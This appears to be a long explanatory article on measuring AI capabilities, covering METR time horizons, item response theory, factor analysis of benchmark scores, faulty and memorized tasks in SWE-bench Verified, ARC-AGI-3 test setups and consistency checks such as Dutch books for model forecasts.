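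When the slope is shallow, small changes in score produce implausibly large changes in the horizon. At a slope of 0.1, a model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks would have a horizon of about 15,000 hours. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. Price was no better than video length as a measure of difficulty. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to what the client had paid.

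The scale can also stop working as models improve. On the science test GPQA, long questions were clearly harder than short ones for weaker models but barely harder for the best models. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong may be difficult for reasons other than length, or their answer keys may be wrong.

### Newer figures and real work

No comparison across so many fields seems to have appeared since. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with estimates for models released up to spring 2026, mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns there that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, and it introduced harder tasks in November 2026. It still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

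The newest evidence compares benchmark tasks with real work in the same field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (November 2026), uses data from two AI companies to estimate the length of task their agents complete 80% of the time. The result was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and a general index of model ability were 33 and 41 times longer.

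Some of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it well may finish much faster. A job that METR would count as two hours could therefore appear in a company's records as 20 minutes. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and results a program can check, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. If a tester takes one field's horizon from benchmarks and another's from real jobs, the difference may have little to do with the fields.

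### Do horizons measure what developers train for?

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, objected that METR's tasks closely match what developers train their models to do. Only 14 of the tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving that year. Their descriptions were public, and most involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A developer that trained on similar problems would raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, and the gain might not extend to other work.

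The small number of tasks also made the estimates fragile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours. It failed all of the perhaps six tasks that took two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The 95% interval for the later Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

The post also suggested that the choice of curve might have produced the steady doubling of horizons. A METR employee tried a different curve and still found exponential growth, which largely answers that point. The objection about the tasks is stronger. A researcher who helped write METR's original study replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of a list of ways people overrate or misread the measure. METR has since added tasks, but most are still software work.

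The horizons are still valid, since a model that has trained heavily on programming really is better at it. But a longer horizon in programming than in computer use may mostly reflect how much training the model had in each. METR also noted in its cross-field study that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and mark, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Fields without such tasks are missing from the comparison. Management and nursing, for example, are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the nine benchmarks barely tested the skills they need.

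### Estimating ability and difficulty together

METR's formula assumes that human time measures difficulty. Item response theory, which exam designers use, estimates difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula is a special case in which the difficulty is the logarithm of the time people take and the ability is the logarithm of the horizon.

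To see how the method separates ability from difficulty, suppose that two models take both invented tests, that the questions within each test are equally hard, and that *a* is 1:

| | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 50% |
| Model Y | 50% | 20% |

In log-odds, X scores 1.39 in chemistry and 0 in law, while Y scores 0 and −1.39. Both models score 1.39 lower in law, so the law test is harder by that amount. X scores 1.39 higher than Y in both fields, so a single ability for each model explains all four scores. If Y had scored 50% in law as well, X would be better at chemistry but no better at law, and the calculation would need a separate ability for each field.

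With thousands of questions and many models, a computer finds the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit all the answers. But these difficulties only describe how hard the questions are for the models in the data. If all the models have had little practice in law, the law questions will get high difficulty estimates, and the shared weakness will be hidden, as it is with a trend line. Adding people's answers to the same questions could show which ones are hard only for models.

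### How much does one general ability explain?

If a single ability explained nearly all scores, a tester could predict a model's result in a new field from its results elsewhere. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities behind many scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares each task to an exam question and each model to a person taking the exam. The analysis separates the variation in scores that tasks share from the variation specific to each task.

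Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews two earlier analyses, which found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 90%. In people, one factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores.

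Part of the reason is that models, unlike people, come in generations. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which raises all the correlations. He therefore also analysed four benchmarks within separate periods. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began to specialise in reasoning.

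The fall is weak evidence that general ability has split into separate abilities, because the last period contains only four models. With four models and four tests, the largest factor would explain roughly 60% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. By then, the best models were also near the maximum score on two of the benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, so the small differences between them were mostly noise. Krakauer says more data are needed to confirm the change.

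A much larger study, by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard of open models. The researchers compared six possible structures, including these three:

| Assumed abilities | Error in explaining correlations (lower is better) | Accuracy on answers left out of the analysis (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
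|---|---|---|
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The combined structure did best overall, which supports the idea of a general ability. But a structure of separate, unrelated abilities predicted the held-out answers just as well. The general ability helps explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together, while predicting whether a model will get a particular question right also requires knowing how it does on that benchmark. The separate abilities are more interesting to a tester because, like effective robustness, they measure how far a model is above or below what its general level would predict.

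Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 separate models would. Size also accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so a general factor doesn't prove that learning one subject helps with another. The training experiments described earlier are better evidence of whether skills transfer, and they found that practice in mathematics could help or harm other skills.

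### Different kinds of work at one company

The most detailed recent figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. It estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for those of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also differed greatly between kinds of task. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two that complete this list:

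| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Broader categories differed less. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, between August and October, the figures were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Averaging over a category hides some of the variation within it.

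As with the chemistry and law scores, the gap between 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models may exist because one task takes less time than the other. OpenAI's figures allow a rough test. In October, the success rate was 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% on tasks that take four to eight, so doubling the length divided the odds of success by about 1.6. At that rate, length alone could explain the 11-fold difference in odds between monitoring and coding only if the coding tasks took people almost 40 times as long. That is possible if a typical check takes ten minutes and a typical piece of code takes most of a day, but the kind of work probably matters too.

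Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, which could distort comparisons between kinds of task. If they give agents every routine check but only the most awkward coding jobs, the gap between the two will look larger than it would on random samples. OpenAI warns that changes in what staff delegate may also have affected the improvement since March. A fairer comparison would give agents randomly chosen tasks of each kind that take people about the same time.

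Even so, writing code has the lowest rate on the list, and developers emphasise it heavily in training. Agents that do well on programming benchmarks can fail at most of the programming in one specialised part of the same company, so "programming" may be too broad a field to have a single score.

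## What still separates models that get nearly everything right?

Scores near the maximum differ so little that it is hard to tell which model is better. Suppose Model A answers 490 of 500 questions correctly and Model B answers 495. B makes half as many errors, which matters to anyone who relies on its answers. But if the two models fail entirely different questions, McNemar's test gives a 30% probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 if the models were equally accurate. Even if B's five failures are all among A's ten, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the resulting 5 to 0 is still 6%.

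Testers need more questions to compare models that rarely make errors. If two models answer separate sets of questions, the difference between error rates of 50% and 25% reaches statistical significance with about 27 questions per model. The difference between 2% and 1%, which is also a halving, requires about 1,130 per model.

### When the answer key is wrong

More questions won't help if the key contains wrong answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them. If a model's own mistakes never happen to match the key's, the scores look like this:

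| True accuracy | Score on the test | Share of lost marks due to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.2% | 17% |
| 98% | 96.0% | 51% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 80% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 100% |

As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of those they are marked wrong on. A model that scores 99% on this test must have matched some of the errors in the answer key, which is easiest to do if it has seen the key.

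Identical top scores can be a sign of such a ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on three generations of puzzles designed to be new to AI systems. Of the entries since June 2026, ten score exactly 98.5% on the oldest test, ARC-AGI-1, and none scores higher. All ten may be failing the same few puzzles, but we can't tell from the scores whether those puzzles are faulty or just very hard.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

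OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older programming test. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Each task gives a model the description of a real fault in an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the repair. The model changes the code, which must pass tests that the model can't see. These tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

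OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

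- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

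If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. OpenAI examined only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the audit couldn't measure how often the tests for easy tasks accepted a bad fix.

The ceiling was not a firm limit, however, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web-development project Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned about the repair in training, which let it meet a requirement that a skilled programmer would have had to guess.

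OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original repair or exact details of some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the experiment proves that the models had seen some of the tasks before, but not how much this raised their scores. But when scores are nearly perfect, even a few memorized repairs are enough to change which model comes first.

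### The replacement wore out too

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which automatic checks flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole test was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

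If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%. The top score was 80.3%, so at least 10 points of it must have come from broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, models may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Because broken tasks can raise a score as well as limit it, adding 30 points to every model's result would not correct for them.

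### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

SWE-bench Verified used old repairs from public projects, so contamination was always likely. ARC-AGI-3 avoids that problem with turn-based games made for the test. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve every game. At launch in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

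ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before the launch. For each level, it recorded the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with that median, so a model that eventually finishes a level by pressing buttons at random gets less credit than one that works out the rules.

The table shows how quickly the leading scores rose:

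| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the jump in September came from a change in the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups on the same games. In the standard setup, used for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses features that the developer built for its own models. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense conversations that would otherwise be too long. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the developer-specific one.

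*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the same gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one. The perfect score shows that Astra can work out the games' rules. It scored 30 points lower on the same games because, without its earlier reasoning, it often fails to keep track of what it has learned. The adapted setup both preserves reasoning and condenses conversations, so the comparison doesn't show which helps more.

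GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning turned off. In the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning. The model may have done worse at low effort than with no reasoning because it did some of its thinking in hidden reasoning, which then disappeared, instead of in the notes.

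The choice of setup can also change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's main results table, Fable 5.2 is behind Astra, with 97.7%. The adapted result is more useful to a buyer who will use a model with its developer's own software. To judge how well the models themselves manage information, the standard result is more useful, and it is also further from saturation.

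ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models very well, so it can help in choosing a cheaper model even if it no longer separates the leading ones. Among the weaker models released in September and October, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't consider them proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Each game is new to the model, but by September developers had known the format for months. The scores can't show how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games rather than from a broader ability to learn.

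### Requiring every variant to be right

One way to separate models that get nearly everything right on an old test is to ask each question in 20 versions and count it only if the model answers all of them correctly. If errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy would pass 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of the questions. A model with 99.5% accuracy would pass 90%, so a gap of 1.5 points would grow to 23.

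Errors on versions of the same question are correlated because they often share a cause. A model that doesn't know a fact, misunderstands a concept or can't do a calculation will usually fail in any wording. Only slips, such as miscopying a digit, are close to random. At GPT-4.1's average accuracy on TruthfulQA, for example, independent errors would have brought its strict accuracy down to 22% with just five wordings, but the actual figure was 58.5%.

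The 98% model's strict accuracy could therefore be almost anything from 60% to 98%. If all its errors fall on the same 2% of questions, it passes 98%. If it never misses the same question twice, its errors are spread over 40% of the questions and it passes 60%. In the first case, it would beat a 99.5% model with independent errors, even though it makes four times as many mistakes. Strict accuracy measures how many questions a model can reliably answer, which can't be determined from average accuracy alone.

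In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a related argument about METR's time horizons, which require a model to succeed only half the time. Commentators worried that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Marcus replied that the tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success. That is true, but a stricter standard also needs better tasks, because no model can reach 95% if 10% of the tasks are broken.

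Faulty questions distort scores even more when a test has many variants. If 1% of variants are faulty, a question with 20 variants has an 18% chance of including a faulty one, so a perfect model would score only 82%. The human checks described earlier suggest that 1% is optimistic for paraphrases written by a model. The method is safer with changes that a program can verify, such as new numbers or reversible encodings. Even then, it will eventually stop separating the best models. A model with 99.9% accuracy and independent errors would pass 98% of the questions, and the tester would need far more than 20 variants to see a difference.

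### Making the questions harder on demand

A tester can use a program to generate questions at any chosen difficulty instead of repeating questions. The baker could sell rolls, bake more, give some to a neighbour and so on for as many steps as the tester likes, and the program would always calculate the answer.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it finishes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

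*n* = log(0.5) / log(*p*)

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a problem of about 69 steps without a mistake. For a model that gets 99.9% right, that length is about 693 steps. The two models would score 97.0% and 99.7% on three-step problems, which are hard to tell apart, but testing them on longer problems would show the tenfold difference in the length they can handle.

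School problems from Mirzadeh and colleagues show the same pattern on a small scale. GPT-4o was about 2 points ahead of o1-preview before the researchers added two relevant clauses to each problem, and 6 points behind afterward.

A generator measures how far one skill extends before mistakes accumulate, but it doesn't make the problem deeper. A baker's problem with 693 steps still needs only school arithmetic. On very long problems, a model may also fail because it hits its output limit or loses its place in the text, and a tester who wants to measure arithmetic would have to rule out those causes.

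Generated problems stop separating models once the models find a method that works equally well at any length. If a model can run code, it can translate the baker's problem into a short program, which makes 693 steps hardly more difficult than three. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when it wrote Python programs to produce its Brainfuck code. Developers can also train models on generated problems, as JetBrains did for Mellum 2 with a library of automatically generated puzzles. A developer that uses the same generator as the tester can train its model at every level of difficulty.

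### Keeping questions private or writing new ones

Secret questions protect against the kind of recall that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. ARC Prize has two hidden sets of puzzles, one fully private and one "semi-private", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organization reports leading scores only on those sets. The scores for Astra come from the semi-private set. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so it can't be certain that they stay secret.

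Keeping test questions secret makes faulty ones harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect them. Testers can compensate by having people solve the questions first. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it. This makes impossible puzzles unlikely, but the method works less well for questions that only a few specialists can answer.

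After its first audit, OpenAI also recommended that specialists write new tasks privately, and gave its own GDPval as an example. In GDPval, trained reviewers grade the whole answer instead of running a fixed set of tests, so a sound solution doesn't fail because of an unexpected function name. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Using public material takes fewer, but that material was often written for another purpose. For example, programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench Verified to check particular repairs, and didn't design them to accept every valid alternative.

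New questions, such as those from the 2026 linguistics olympiad, test whether a model can solve unseen examples of a known kind of problem. They no longer separate models once that kind of problem becomes easy. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, and a leak isn't needed to explain the rise. Astra solved the games by writing down rules, coordinates and plans in a compact notation of its own, and it would probably have little trouble with another batch of similar games.

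### Longer tasks

METR's experience shows how difficult it is to stay ahead of improving models by adding longer tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged its collection in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated.

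When a model fails so few tasks, its time horizon is mostly guesswork. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The choice of method also matters more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Switching to a new set of tasks also shortened the doubling time of horizons since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

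METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model would reach 32 hours in about a month and 160 hours, or four working weeks, in a little over nine months.

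People can't supply the comparison times nearly as fast. The blog post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That doesn't include writing the tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, the hours needed for the same number of tasks double too.

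The human times are also less exact than they look. METR's published method averages the times of the people who succeed at a task, and uses an estimate when nobody does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is much better established than any single horizon. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that couldn't be tested with the data and could affect the trend too.

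Longer software tasks, like the longer videos mentioned earlier, are not always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tester who makes tasks longer should check that they are actually harder for models.

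AI research includes a lot of work that no program can mark, such as choosing what to study next, so METR's November tests included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and in another they rated philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models rated the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But on coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

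So work that is hard to score can still separate the best models from capable people. But it doesn't separate the models from one another if all their designs are useless. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, and as they do, METR will need reviewers who can tell a good design from an excellent one. Expert time then limits marking as well as setting the tasks.

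### Counting what a right answer costs

When two models both solve everything, a tester can still compare how much money, how many attempts or, in a game, how many actions each one used. GPT-6 Astra's scores in the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3 were close at every level of reasoning effort, but the costs differed more. It scored 96.7% for $23,457 with no reasoning and 98.6% for $17,332 at maximum effort.

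Cost keeps falling after accuracy has stopped improving. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* reports that the cost of one correct answer on the science test GPQA has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. But price also depends on computer hardware and on what a company chooses to charge, which it can halve overnight without changing the model. The number of attempts or actions a model takes is a better measure for comparing ability.

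The number of actions no longer separates AI from people, although ARC Prize had expected it to do so even after AI could finish the games. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. Action counts can still separate one model from another, but only until the models approach the fewest moves a game allows.

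Models can also differ in how much time they save the people who work with them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

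This design avoids two of the problems with longer tasks. METR doesn't need to know how long the job would take without AI, and the result is a running time rather than a pass or fail, so better models can keep lowering it. But the pilot covered only one task, and Fable 5's advantage may be larger or smaller on others. The script can't run faster than the hardware allows, so once both groups get close to that limit well within eight hours, METR will need a harder script.

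## How can answers be tested when nobody knows the right one?

Some of the questions people most want to ask a model have no answer key. Nobody can look up the chance of a recession in 2030 or reliably grade the moves of a chess program that plays better than any person. But a tester can still check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. If a model gives a football team a 40% chance of getting through the group stage of a tournament and a 50% chance of winning the tournament, at least one of these figures must be wrong, because a team can't win without getting through the group stage. The tester can't tell from the contradiction alone which figure is wrong.

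Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in general form. If a relation *R* between questions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ guarantees a relation *S* between their true answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then

*R*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *S*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)

and a model whose answers break *S* has made at least one mistake. Agreement between paraphrases is the simplest case, because two wordings of one question have the same true answer.

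Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces it to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu for testing programs whose correct output nobody knows. For example, an engineer may not know the length of the shortest route from A to B, but knows it can't be longer than the shortest route from A to C plus the shortest from C to B. Engineers can use one such rule to check millions of automatically generated cases. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applied 36 rules to three language models in about 560,000 tests.

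### A bet that can't lose

For probabilities, a bet can measure the size of a contradiction. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite. If it means these figures, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets makes a profit either way:

| | The event happens | The event doesn't happen |
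|---|---|---|
| Received for the two tickets | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Paid out | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Profit | $0.10 | $0.10 |

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bettor would buy the tickets instead of selling them. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this theorem to test language models without an answer key.

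Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure inconsistency as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked:

profit = max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

*p*ᵢ is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the best stakes are half a ticket on each side, for a profit of 5 cents. This figure is also a minimum for the model's error, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong by 5 percentage points or more, whatever the right probability is.

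Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a measure that is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, it is

−2 log( √(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*) )

This gives about 0.01 for 60% and 50%, and the researchers chose 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. It gives about 0.06 for 89% and 1%, whose sum is also 10 points away from 100%. The larger penalty makes sense because the 89% implies that the opposite has an 11% chance, 11 times the chance the model gave it directly.

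### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than people. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Swapping the two sides' positions shouldn't change the rating for the player whose turn it is. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either, if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

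Swapping sides changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 chess positions from a database of games. Rotating or reflecting the board changed it by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the difference. However, the researchers tried seven rotations and reflections per position and recorded the largest change, which also raises the rate.

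Rare contradictions can still matter in play. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, the engine gave Black no chance. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced such contradictions only three- to sevenfold. A guided search for contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did.

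The same study tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasts. The table shows how often their answers strongly violated each rule:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction, as with a world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
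| Bayes' rule: P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers took the last row as a sign that complex checks might keep exposing errors as models improve. But part of the contrast comes from the scoring. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 4 percentage points counted as a strong violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to more than 20 points above or below 100%.

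The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, it refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Lawyers may disagree about whether any of these suspects should get bail, but hardly anyone would argue that a suspect should be refused it with the better record and granted it with the worse one.

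### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be right?

Paleka and colleagues checked in 2024 whether consistency predicts accuracy. They used questions that had since been resolved, but only after the models' training data ended, and measured accuracy with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The forecasters were models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, with various prompts. A positive correlation in the table means that more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate:

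| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency under the conditional rule in the first row was a good guide to accuracy on both sets, while several other checks were poor guides on at least one. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and paraphrases but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. That may be one reason the conditional check was more informative.

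Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, so some of these correlations may reflect general ability. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a benchmark unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those of the combined checks. Another measure of inconsistency, based on how much a forecast would vary by chance, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures are imprecise because there were so few forecasters and many were versions of the same models.

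### Newer models

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 events on the next trading day. In one example, a model gave 40.0% to a small fall and 38.3% to a small rise, which add up to 78.3%, but it gave 81.7% to a small move in either direction.

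The average guaranteed profit per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was therefore the most consistent of the 15 models, ahead of much newer and stronger ones. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, and a different setting might change the order.

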